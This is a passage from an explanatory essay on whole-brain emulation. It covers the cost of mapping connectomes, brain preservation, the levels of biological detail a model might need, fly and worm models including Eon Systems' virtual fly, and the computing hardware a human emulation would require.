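Larger attempts are under way. The US National Institutes of Health is funding a centre that will image 10 cubic millimetres, a fiftieth of a mouse brain, with a method that could scale to the whole brain (NIH, *BRAIN CONNECTS* grant summary). Work in Cambridge funded by a 2024 grant also aims to map complete mammalian brains (Wellcome, *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*). The most recent complete map is still of an insect. In September, Januszewski and Jain announced that Google, the Janelia research campus and their partners had mapped a male fly's brain and central nervous system (*5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*,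 2026). Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* gives the total as 166,000 neurons.

### What it would cost

Schons estimates that the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent projects on small animals such as fruit flies have cut this to about $100. Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches, and for rodents proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. To map a human connectome for a billion dollars, the total cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

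In Wellcome's projection for a mouse, most of the money goes to proofreading, which would cost $7–21 billion, compared with $200–300 million for imaging. Payne, who adapts the same projection, adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons automatically. He says proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total, but these figures put it at about 87% at the bottom of the range and 95% at the top. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates the labour at about 100,000 person-years, or roughly three hours per neuron. A large mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, so the projection must already rely on many neurons taking much less time.

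Schons now thinks a complete mouse map could be made in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. He bases this on expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER, a Google program that rejects implausible connections between fragments by comparing them with thousands of human-checked neurons. Later in the same essay, he estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and further ones tens of millions, so the $100 million is best read as a rough target.

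PATHFINDER alone would not be enough. Schons gives its proofreading speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If a person must work with the program throughout, proofreading a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. At the wages implied by Wellcome's projection, that would cost between $260 million and $780 million. The $100 million claim therefore depends on barcodes or better software removing most of the remaining work. Payne expects barcodes to do this and predicts a hundredfold cut in total cost, but the method is his own organisation's, and its results so far come from small pieces of tissue.

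At PATHFINDER's speed, a human brain would take about nine million person-years of work, so a human scan requires software that needs almost no human help. Schons reports that many experts expect such software soon. Microscopes would then be the largest cost. At about $175,000 to $250,000 each, 16,000 light-sheet microscopes would cost $3–4 billion and could finish a single pass in a year, if the hypothetical combination worked. For a ten-year scan, beam-deflecting electron microscopes at $500,000 each would cost about $24 billion. Extrapolating from the mouse, Schons's own estimate is about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for later ones.

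### Could the person survive the scan?

No method of scanning a living brain comes close to the necessary resolution. Magnetic resonance imaging is harmless, but the finest voxels Sandberg and Bostrom cite for it were about 3.5 micrometres across, and those came from specialised microscopy of tiny samples. Each would hold over 30 million of the voxels in their proposed scan. X-rays can resolve much smaller details, but at a resolution of 50 nanometres the dose is enough to kill yeast cells.

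Light does little damage at low power but scatters in tissue. Even three-photon microscopes, which use long wavelengths to reduce the scattering, can image only 1 to 1.3 millimetres deep, and they show cells and dendrites but not the finest axons. Ultrasound goes deeper. Zanichelli and colleagues think it could in theory reach a resolution of 15 to 25 micrometres at high frequencies, which is fine enough to tell neurons apart but several hundred times too coarse to show the wiring.

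That leaves machines small enough to work inside the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss a proposal to station about a trillion of them in or on neurons, where they would record activity and work out the connections. A fibre network to carry the data out would take up 30 cubic centimetres, about 41% of the volume of blood in the brain, and might obstruct circulation if it ran through the vessels. Another idea is to replace the brain piece by piece with artificial parts that do the same work. The machines doing this would have to read living tissue and connect to it without disturbing it. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that anyone who could do that could also take apart and record a dead brain, which is easier. The first emulation will therefore almost certainly come from a brain that the scan destroyed.

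### Preserving the brain

The brain's synapses must also still be intact when it is imaged. Connectome projects are good evidence that chemical fixation can preserve synapses in small pieces of brain. In the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, software detected 523 million synapses, and researchers have traced neurons through a similar piece of human cortex. Collins and colleagues add that improved stains now penetrate whole mouse brains evenly.

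A human brain is much harder to preserve. It is about 13 times as wide as a mouse brain, and the time a chemical takes to diffuse through tissue grows with the square of the distance, so fixative soaking in from the surface would take about 180 times as long to reach the middle. Deep tissue could decay in the meantime. Pumping the fixative through the blood vessels soon after death would work better, but an area behind a blocked vessel might get very little. A well-preserved sample from one part of the brain would therefore be weak evidence that the rest was well preserved.

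Sandberg and Bostrom want fixation to preserve the necessary chemical information as well as the fine structure. A synapse may still be visible after some of the molecules that set its strength have moved or broken down, and a connectome project that only needs to find synapses would not detect the loss. Researchers have resolved about 20 proteins in expanded tissue, but not across a whole mammalian brain.

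Sandberg and Bostrom suggest filling large gaps left by lost tissue with generic neurons and connections, based on what is normal for that part of the brain. This might keep the emulation working, but it would lack any memories or skills that depended on the lost tissue. With enough such patches, an attempt at an individual emulation would become more like a generic one.

Even perfect fixation would not prevent the amnesia that Sandberg and Bostrom expect. Besides the pattern of firing, the scan could lose calcium levels, neuromodulators moving between cells, and how depleted each synapse's vesicles are. An electron microscope could count the vesicles, though dying may well have changed their number. Lasting synaptic changes take minutes to hours to develop, so the emulation would probably not remember at least the last minutes before death and perhaps the last few hours, which might include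 the volunteer's arrival at the clinic.

### Finding out too late

Choosing the wrong things to record would cause a worse loss. Suppose the makers imaged the wiring and a dozen proteins, deleted the raw images, and discovered two years later that the model needed measurements of a thirteenth protein to set the strength of its synapses. If the scanner had destroyed each layer as it went, they could no longer measure that protein in that brain. They could estimate it from other people's brains, but the emulation would resemble the original person less.

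Slices on tape offer some protection. Sandberg and Bostrom describe them as a permanent library that researchers can restain and re-image wherever needed. But a stain can only reveal molecules that survived the original fixation, and storing a whole human brain this way would require preserving an enormous number of fragile slices for years.

The makers could instead record many more molecules from the start. Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron's activity might need hundreds of molecular labels. At five labels per pass, 200 of them would take 40 passes. Even the fast hypothetical microscope would need 640,000 microscope-years for this, more than the beam-deflecting electron microscope would need for the wiring alone. It would be far cheaper to find out which labels matter before anyone scans a person, by scanning whole mouse brains and checking whether the resulting models behave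 like the mice.

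## How much biological detail the first emulations would need

How much a scan has to record depends on what the model will use. A model that tracks only which neurons fire needs the wiring, the strength of each synapse and a few facts about each cell, while one that also tracks the proteins inside every synapse needs far more. Nobody yet knows how much of this detail a working emulation could leave out.

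### The eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom rank brain models on an eleven-level scale, adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the 2007 workshop. From level 4 onwards, each level generally includes the detail in the previous one and adds more.

| Level | Name | What the model keeps track of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Computational module | Information and how the brain processes it, as in classic AI programs |
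| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions, each treated as one unit, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analogue network population | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Each neuron's firing, and the changing state of its synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in many small segments of each neuron |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism in each segment |
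| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | The positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Models further down the table need more computing power but less theory. Scientists understand well the basic mechanics of how molecules push on one another, but to build a level 1 model, they would have to know how the brain represents ideas and reasons with them.

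The step from level 4 to level 5 matters because dendrites do some computing of their own. Signals that arrive on the same branch can combine in ways they would not on different branches, so parts of a single neuron can act like a small network. A compartment model can include this, but a spiking model that treats the neuron as a point cannot.

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about less detailed models. Another two thought parts of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, although mature emulations could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to one person's brain. He expected that level 6 or beyond would probably be necessary to include all the effects of ion channels, chemical messengers inside the cell and the randomness of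 synapses.

The poll is weak evidence because it rested on judgement, as did the workshop's choice of scanning resolution. The 13 participants Sandberg and Bostrom thank by name include philosophers and an economist. The range most favoured, levels 4 to 6, is also wide. At level 4 the makers could probably work from a good connectome and some knowledge of cell types, but at level 6 they would need chemical concentrations in every segment of every neuron.

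### Scale separation

Any level above single atoms leaves something out, which is safe only if the brain has scale separation.

Sandberg and Bostrom use a laser as an example of scale separation. Inside a laser, an enormous number of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field and together produce a few patterns of light, called modes, which grow and fade according to fairly simple rules. A physicist can simulate the modes accurately without simulating the atoms. Turbulence in a fluid lacks this separation. Small eddies feed into large ones, so predicting the large-scale flow requires simulating the small scale too. Engineers do estimate the average drag on an aircraft without following every eddy, but they use formulas fitted to experiments.

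Whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain resembled a turbulent fluid, in which small-scale details can change large-scale behavior. If a neuron's firing often depended on the exact positions of a few molecules, a level 4 model would have to average or guess their effect, because it contains no molecules. The model might still produce interesting brain-like activity, but the causes would differ from those in the brain, so it would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

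The brain can be sensitive to small disturbances and still have scale separation. In experiments, stimulating a single neuron has influenced an animal's decisions about what it senses. A level 4 model contains that neuron, so it could reproduce the effect. The model would fail only if events below its level often had such effects in ways its rules did not capture.

Noise is a good reason to think that a cut-off exists somewhere. Heat jostles every molecule in the brain and synapses often fail to transmit, yet people think coherently, so thought probably does not depend on the finest details. This also answers a common worry that a digital computer cannot copy an analogue brain. A number with M binary digits can represent a signal with a signal-to-noise ratio of about:

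20 × log10(2^M) ≈ 6M decibels

Electrical recordings from brain tissue show voltage swings of around a millivolt against background noise of tens of microvolts. If the noise is 10 microvolts, the signal-to-noise ratio is 100, which seven binary digits can represent, and computers routinely use 16 or 32. The argument that ordinary digital precision is enough is weaker for the chemistry inside a synapse, where a process may involve so few molecules that its outcome depends on chance. The model would then need artificial randomness with the right statistics.

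Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places for the cut-off. One is the synapse, where a simple rule for signals and strengths might replace the detailed chemistry. Another is between modelling individual molecules and modelling only their concentrations. They think it less likely that modellers could skip single neurons and use small columns of cortex as the basic units. Researchers could settle the matter one circuit at a time by building the same circuit at levels 4, 5 and 6 and comparing each version with living tissue. If level 5 matched the tissue as well as level 6 did, they could leave out the extra chemistry for that circuit. The answer may differ between parts of the brain, so a human emulation could mix levels.

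### Why the first emulations might be the most detailed

Sandberg and Bostrom predict that early emulations may need more detail than later ones, and the history of neuron models gives this some support. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how ion currents produce a spike. In 2003 Eugene Izhikevich analysed these equations and derived a much simpler model with only two variables. By his count it reproduces 21 known features of neurons' firing, compared with 19 for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and needs about a ninetieth of the computation. The makers of a first emulation might likewise have to run a very detailed model before anyone could work out how to simplify it.

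But extra detail is useful only if the makers can find values for the extra parameters. Sandberg and Bostrom report that most estimates of the number of different human proteins are around 100,000, and researchers have so far resolved about 20 in expanded brain tissue. A level 7 model would therefore rest largely on guesses, and bad guesses could make it less accurate than a level 4 model. In fitting experiments at level 5, different combinations of ion channels can produce the same firing, so a modeller may not need to measure every channel. But the combinations that work are isolated from one another, so changing one value without adjusting the others will usually make the neuron fire wrongly.

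The prediction also depends on how much animal research comes first. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy in worms, young zebrafish and flies. Researchers would record the activity, wiring and molecules of the same animal, then find out which of these a faithful model needs. If they did this thoroughly, and repeated it in mice, they could drop most of the unnecessary detail before anyone scanned a person. A first human emulation built in a hurry would be more likely to include extra biology in case it mattered.

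### Glia, neuromodulators and other complications

Many things besides spikes and synapses might affect what a brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom informally estimate whether an emulation would need each one and how hard each would be to include.

| Needed for emulation? | Feature | Difficulty if needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | Short-term changes in synapses | Minor |
| Very likely | Neurotransmitters, neuromodulators and ion channels not yet discovered in 2008 | Minor |
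| Likely | Spinal cord | Minor |
| Somewhat likely | Chemicals that spread through the space between cells | Medium |
| Somewhat likely | Hormones and other chemistry from the body | Medium |
| Somewhat likely | New neurons and the regrowth of connections | Medium |
| Possible | Glia | Minor |
| Possible | Electric fields from neighbouring neurons | Medium |
| Very unlikely | True randomness | Medium to profound |
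| Very unlikely | Brain activity at the moment of scanning, quantum computation or analogue computation | Profound |

The table's estimates are convenient for anyone who hopes to build an emulation, since the features likely to matter are all fairly easy to include and none of the very hard ones is likely to be needed. The low estimate for quantum computation seems right, because calculations suggest that the relevant quantum states in neurons would last at most about 10^-13 seconds, about a ten-billionth as long as a spike.

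The estimate for neuromodulators has held up less well. These are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how neurons respond to other signals, often across a wide area. About 200 were known in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that matching the remaining receptors to their chemicals would take about 20 years and reveal around 50 more transmitters. They rated the undiscovered ones a minor problem because they would resemble the known ones. They also called modelling all these interactions "a sizeable challenge", which has proved the better forecast. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues found that brain models still largely omit neuromodulation, and that sensors can track only a small fraction of these chemicals in living brains.

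Some signals don't follow the wiring. Nitric oxide passes through cell membranes and can travel 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres from the cell that releases it. At the density of neurons in the mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex, a sphere of that radius contains roughly 70 to 540 neurons. A connectome would not list these cells as connected, although a high-resolution scan records the shape of the spaces through which such chemicals spread.

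Glia may also take part in the brain's computing. Waves of calcium spread through networks of glia, which can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. If an emulation had to model glia in as much detail as neurons, it would need at least ten times as much storage. The computing load would rise less, because calcium waves take seconds or longer. Zanichelli and colleagues list glia, gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and specific proteins among the features whose importance scientists understand poorly.

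### Learning, from milliseconds to weeks

Plasticity involves several processes that run at very different speeds. At the fastest scale, the order in which two neurons fire can determine whether the synapse between them grows stronger or weaker, and a timing difference of less than five milliseconds can matter. The resulting change may last much longer than the spikes that caused it.

Over tens of milliseconds to seconds, a busy synapse may temporarily strengthen, or weaken as it runs short of neurotransmitter. Modellers can represent this with one to three extra numbers per synapse, and many already do.

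Lasting changes in synaptic strength develop over minutes to hours. Sandberg and Bostrom report that scientists had linked about 200 kinds of molecule to these changes, though many may be backups for a few core functions. Long-term changes also require neurons to switch genes on or off, which takes minutes to hours. Over hours to days, some of the spines that carry synapses appear or vanish, but most last for months. Over weeks and months, dendrites grow and retract branches, and a few brain regions add new neurons.

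Most current whole-brain models keep their synapses fixed or allow only short-term changes. To work out the rules for lasting change, researchers would like to watch the same synapses in a working brain for days and see how each responds to its own history of activity. But the microscopes that can show every synapse destroy the tissue, so they can image it only once. Researchers have worked out learning rules by stimulating neurons in set patterns in the laboratory, but nobody knows whether those rules hold for natural activity. Most tests of today's models also last only seconds, so modellers gain little by adding a doubtful rule.

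Sandberg and Bostrom think a few changing quantities per synapse would probably cover most of the plasticity that scientists have observed. They leave open whether a model would also need to include the network of genes.

### What a fixed-synapse person could do

Sandberg and Bostrom write that an emulation without any synaptic change would probably be "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", the inability to form new long-term memories.

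A fixed-synapse emulation of a retired surgeon could, if everything else worked, speak, recognise her children, remember medical school and explain how to remove an appendix. She could hold a phone number in mind for a few seconds, since working memory may depend more on continuing activity than on changes to synapses. If the model included short-term adaptation, she could also get used to a repeated noise. But half an hour into a conversation, she would have forgotten how it began. She could not learn her visitor's name, and she would keep forgetting that she was an emulation.

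An emulated surgeon whose synapses could not change would be worse off than most people with amnesia. Someone with damage to the hippocampus, which helps form memories of events, can often still learn a physical skill because synapses elsewhere in the brain keep changing. The surgeon could practise for a year without improving. Her operators could give her written notes, or restart her from the same saved state for each short task. This might be enough for a second opinion on an X-ray, but not for a job that takes weeks to learn.

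It is uncertain how long an emulation with fixed synapses would stay coherent. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation could probably run for a few days without new neurons, but they don't say the same about synaptic change. Some sceptics expect a fixed-synapse model to behave plausibly for no more than seconds or minutes.

### When the learning rules are slightly wrong

If the makers do include lasting plasticity, small mistakes in its rules could accumulate, and a personality test on the first day would not detect the problem. Suppose a rule strengthened a group of synapses by an extra 1% each day and nothing corrected it. They would be 7% too strong after a week, 35% after a month and nearly 38 times too strong after a year. Real brains have mechanisms that push activity back towards normal. Including these in the model might slow the drift, but they would have to be accurate too.

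The result might resemble the effect of a drug. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories, and some antidepressants change how people process emotion. Lack of sleep also disrupts memory storage. In each case, a modest change in chemistry alters how a person learns, feels or behaves but leaves them recognisable. By contrast, some people who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can still think and talk. These cases suggest that moment-to-moment thinking can survive considerable damage, while learning and mood are more sensitive to chemistry.

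The comparison is limited because sedatives act on the signals between neurons within minutes, so their effects don't isolate the role of the learning rules. A drugged brain also keeps all its normal mechanisms for recovering. An emulation with a wrong learning rule might enter a state that no living brain could reach, and its makers would have no medical experience to guide them.

### Forty years of modelling the worm

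C. elegans should be the easiest test, since it has only 302 neurons and its first connectome dates from 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete maps of individual worms, yet no model reproduces everything the worm does.

One reason is that a map doesn't show how the cells behave. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom noted that scientists still lacked detailed electrical measurements of the worm's neurons, probably because the cells are so small. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes an international effort to show how the worm's behaviour arises from its physiology. The project's software combines electrical models of neurons with a simulation of the worm's soft tissue, and is designed so that others can replace one part without rebuilding the rest.

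BAAIWorm, a more recent model, links a worm's nervous system to a simulated body and surroundings and reproduces basic movement. Its synapses are fixed, so it cannot learn, and it does not copy any particular worm. A 2026 review, *From small brains to smart machines*, describes a model of this type that includes the shapes of the neurons, the layout of the muscle fibres and how contractions move the body. Researchers can use such models to check each stage from nerve signal to movement, which is an advance on a wiring diagram alone.

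Better wiring maps probably won't close the remaining gap. Recordings show that the worm's anatomical connections poorly predict how activity spreads through its nervous system. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) take this as a sign that signals outside the synapses are important. The worm is therefore strong evidence that a connectome is not enough. It is weaker evidence about what a model could do with complete electrical and chemical data as well, because researchers have rarely collected even the wiring and the activity of the same animal.

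### What the fly's wiring can predict

The fly has several hundred times as many neurons, but modellers have had more success with it. The Berkeley model, which Shiu and colleagues built, is about as simple as a level 4 model can be. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input it receives from other neurons. The voltage moves towards its resting value of −52 millivolts plus g, over a time T of 20 milliseconds. The input fades over a time τ of 5 milliseconds. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each spike raises g in the next neuron if the first neuron is excitatory and lowers it if the first is inhibitory, in proportion to the number of synapses between them.

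The model's only free parameter was the strength of a single synapse, which the team set to 0.275 millivolts. According to the model's equations, a single spike can fire a resting neuron only if it arrives through about 160 or more excitatory synapses. Fewer synapses are enough if several spikes arrive in quick succession.

Shiu and colleagues tested whether the real wiring mattered. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired in all 100 runs. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs.

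They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and 10 did. It predicted no effect for the other 95, but four of them also made the fly extend its mouthparts. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but guessing "no effect" every time would have scored 87% because most types have no effect. The more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that work, with one false alarm. Of all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this screen.

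One group of touch neurons connects to a grooming neuron through 78 synapses, yet the model predicted that activating the group would barely affect the grooming neuron. Recordings from living flies confirmed this. The team traced the result in the model to three neurons that appear to inhibit the grooming neuron, though they had not yet tested that explanation in flies.

The model's mistakes help show which details it needs. Its neurons never fire unless something drives them. In a real fly, a neuron called Phantom triggers feeding, perhaps by silencing another neuron that normally holds feeding back. In the model that second neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom does nothing. The model also leaves out neuropeptides (small proteins that act as chemical signals), and it failed to predict the role of a neuron called Usnea. When researchers disabled a gene in Usnea that cells need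 to process neuropeptides, feeding changed much as it did when they silenced the whole neuron.

A very simple model can therefore predict a good deal about short reflexes with known inputs and outputs, which is why the team chose feeding and grooming. They warn that the model will do poorly where neurons fire constantly, or where neuromodulators and other signals outside the synapses matter. Much of human thought probably depends on both constant firing and signals outside the synapses.

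### The fly with a virtual body

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, a San Francisco neurotechnology company, announced that it had "uploaded a fruit fly". In a video, a virtual fly walked towards food, stopped to clean dust from its antennae and then ate. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed 91% "behavior accuracy" for a model that used only the connections between neurons, the strengths of those connections, whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, and a simple firing rule.

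The 91% matches the share of correct predictions in the Berkeley study, whose first author, Philip Shiu, is now Eon's head of engineering. That study tested individual predictions about neurons and had no virtual body, so its 91% does not measure how often a virtual fly behaves like a real one.

Two days later, in a more careful account titled *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), Eon Systems reported that its team had joined the Berkeley brain model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and an existing virtual body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar activates the taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model then calculates which other neurons fire.

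The wiring accounts for the path from those sensory neurons to the neurons that signal feeding or grooming, but not for the leg movements. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The Eon team reads only a handful of these neurons, including two for turning and one for forward speed. Separate programs trained to imitate walking flies turn the signals into steps. The team chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body. The visual system runs too, but Eon Systems calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

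Critics thought even the walking proved very little. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues connected a simulated worm nervous system to a virtual fly body. A trained network translated signals from the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the virtual fly walked, although worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus said that any random network attached to Eon's virtual body in this way might produce walking. Shiu partly agreed and told The Transmitter that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

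The Transmitter reports that Eon Systems also used deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to connect brain and body. But Eon says that its walking programs learned by imitation and that people set the links to the brain by hand. In either case, the walking came mostly from training. Eon could measure how much the connectome contributes by shuffling its connections and running the fly again. The earlier shuffling test suggests that feeding would usually fail, while the legs could probably still walk if given the right commands.

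A real brain's wiring may still be a useful starting point for training. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's whole-brain connectome as the layout of a network that learned to move a virtual fly. This network needed less training than networks with other layouts, which suggests that the connectome contains useful structure for movement. But because training determined the network's behaviour, the result doesn't show that a scan alone would make the virtual fly walk.

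New maps could replace some of the parts that Eon supplied. The male fly map that Januszewski and Jain announced in September includes the nerve cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) maps the brain and nerve cord of another fly together. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, the team found that much of the control of behaviour lies in local circuits spread through the nervous system. A handful of steering signals from the brain is therefore probably a poor substitute for the cord. With these maps, modellers can put a simulation of the mapped cord between the brain and the muscles and see whether walking appears without training, though the model would still lack neuromodulators.

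### Can a brain be copied without being understood?

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that modellers can copy a brain if they know its parts and how they interact. Their example is rhythms that might help the brain bind features into a single object. If those rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, an accurate model will produce them even if the modellers don't know what they are for.

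Some critics reply that nobody can characterise the components well enough without knowing what they do. For example, neurons that release the hormone oxytocin fire together in a burst every few minutes while a mother is nursing, which makes her milk flow. This behaviour is easy to describe, but physiologists took decades to reproduce it from the properties of single cells, even though the cells are unusually accessible and everyone knew what the model had to do. In a successful 2008 model, the neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, which in the textbook account only receive signals.

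Timing can also mislead an experimenter. An animal that eats a new food and feels sick several hours later will learn to avoid the taste. In the cortex, a new taste starts molecular changes that last about three hours in one case and eight in another, and these seem to let the animal connect the taste with the later sickness. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depended only on the previous few seconds might find the data meaningless, but knowing that the cells helped the animal avoid poison would give them a reason to look at earlier events.

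The critics also doubt that the brain has only a few types of component. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate of as many as 10,000 types of neuron. If the brain has only a few hundred or a few thousand distinct functional circuits, understanding the circuits might take no more work than measuring all the components. If a human emulation had a seizure as soon as it started, its makers might have to search thousands of component models for the fault without a theory to guide them.

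Sandberg and Bostrom accept that building an emulation requires some theory, though far less than a full explanation of the mind. The Berkeley fly model partly supports their view, since it predicted effects that nobody had programmed into it. But its makers found its mistakes by using what they already knew about which neurons carried taste signals and which moved the mouthparts.

Another approach is to train a digital twin on an animal's behaviour and brain recordings, without modelling the brain's components. This might need little neuroscience, but the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

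The objection is convincing against a plan to scan a human brain, run the model and hope it works, but weaker against a programme that tests each type of neuron, then small circuits, then whole animals, because researchers would learn what the parts do along the way. Both sides would start by mapping a human brain, so they do not have to agree before that work begins.

Their disagreement affects what the first emulation would be like. If its makers had to understand the brain's circuits first, they would probably also know how to simplify them, and perhaps how to change them, so the emulation could need relatively little computing power and be easy to modify. If copying the parts were enough, the emulation would probably include a lot of biological detail that its makers were afraid to remove, and they might be able to run it without knowing how to improve it.

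## What hardware a human emulation needs

An emulation needs more computing power for each biological detail its makers are afraid to leave out. The largest computers of 2026 could just manage to run a fairly simple model of a human brain. A model that tracked the chemistry in every segment of every neuron would need about a million times the computing speed.

### The roadmap's figures

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing speed an emulation needs by multiplying the number of parts in the model by the operations needed to update each part and the number of updates per second. For memory, they multiplied the number of parts by the bytes per part. They used price trends to predict when $1 million would buy a suitable machine. The table gives their results for the levels that most workshop participants favoured, with the speeds recalculated.

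| | Level 4 (spiking) | Level 5 (compartments) | Level 6 (chemical concentrations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts | 10^15 synapses | 10^15 compartments | 10^16 compartments, 100 chemicals in each |
| Memory | 8,000 terabytes | 10,000 terabytes | 1 million terabytes |
| Year for memory | 2019 | 2019 | 2029 |
| Speed as printed (FLOPS) | 10^18 | 10^22 | 10^25 |
| Speed recalculated (FLOPS) | 10^19 | 10^21 to 10^22 | 10^25 |
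| Year for speed, supercomputer trend | 2019 | 2033 | 2044 |
| Year for speed, ordinary-computer trend | 2042 | 2068 | 2087 |

At level 4, 10^15 synapses × 10 operations × 1,000 updates a second gives 10^19 FLOPS, ten times the printed figure. At level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom allow 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, which gives 10^21 FLOPS. Their figure of 10^22 is right only if each compartment needs 1,000 operations per step and there are ten steps per millisecond.

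An appendix to the roadmap contains a much larger error. It assumes 10^11 neurons with 10,000 compartments each and 14 bytes per compartment, and puts the memory at 1.12 × 10^28 bits. The correct calculation is:

10^15 compartments × 14 bytes × 8 bits = 1.12 × 10^17 bits

This is about 14 petabytes. The printed figure is a hundred billion times too large, and Zanichelli and colleagues repeat it as the top of the range for memory. The appendix also gives a speed of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPS, which is a thousand times too low because its 1,200 operations per compartment cover only a millisecond rather than a full second.

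Another error overstates the difficulty of modelling chemicals that spread between cells. A model could divide the brain into cubes 10 micrometres wide. A 1.4-litre brain contains 1.4 × 10^12 of them, not the printed 1.4 × 10^18. That is far fewer than the number of synapses, so a coarse model of a chemical such as nitric oxide would add little to the total hardware requirement.

### What the money buys

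The supercomputer dates in the table are about seven years too early for a budget of $1 million. Sandberg and Bostrom based that trend on Roadrunner, a machine that reached about 10^15 FLOPS in 2008 and cost about $100 million. They expected computing speed per dollar to grow tenfold every 3.7 years. By their formula, $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOPS in about 2026, rather than 2019, the date in the table. The table's dates match the formula only for a machine as expensive as Roadrunner.

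Even the corrected dates were too early. El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, reaches 1.74 × 10^18 FLOPS and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a top supercomputer at $600 million. At that rate, $1 million buys about 3 × 10^15 FLOPS and 9 terabytes of memory. That is enough memory for a model of a mouse brain, but compared with the forecast for 2019 in the roadmap's table, it is only about a 350th of the speed and a 900th of the memory. The memory comparison is a little unfair, because El Capitan's price covers the whole machine and its memory is an expensive kind. Machines bought in 2026 are somewhat better value, but not hundreds of times better.

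The more cautious trend, based on ordinary computers, has done well. For $600 million in 2024, it predicts about 40% of El Capitan's actual speed, whereas the supercomputer trend overestimates that speed by a factor of 75. For a $1 billion project, it gives 10^18 FLOPS in 2023, which was close. It reaches the corrected level 4 figure in about 2030 and the level 5 figure in the 2040s. Sandberg and Bostrom's broad conclusion that human emulation at level 5 should be possible before mid-century therefore still looks reasonable for a very expensive machine.

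### A modern estimate

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate the hardware demands of two models. The simpler one uses point neurons and synapses that each produce a brief rise and fall in current. In the more detailed one, every neuron has five compartments that follow the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and synapses can briefly strengthen or weaken. Neither model has long-term plasticity, neuromodulators or glia, so both would be fixed-synapse emulations.

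In the detailed model, the computer updates everything 10,000 times a second:

86 billion neurons × 3.45 million operations per second ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOPS

170 trillion synapses × 80,000 operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPS

Synapses account for 98% of the computation, and the total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPS. This estimate is close to the corrected level 4 figure by coincidence, since it assumes about a sixth as many synapses but eight times as much computation for each. It is far below the level 5 figure because Sandberg and Bostrom gave each neuron 10,000 compartments instead of five. Nobody knows how many compartments a faithful emulation needs, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that it could be hundreds.

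Some published figures are lower, apparently because they leave out the regular updating of synapses. This probably explains Schons's estimate of only 10^17 to 10^18 FLOPS for a human brain.

The size of large computers is often measured in H100s, processors that Nvidia makes for AI. An H100 can do about 6.7 × 10^13 ordinary operations per second, so 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPS is equivalent to about 209,000 of them. AI companies quote much higher speeds, but those come from circuits specialised for multiplying large, dense tables of numbers. A brain model can't make much use of these because each of its neurons connects to a few thousand others scattered among billions.

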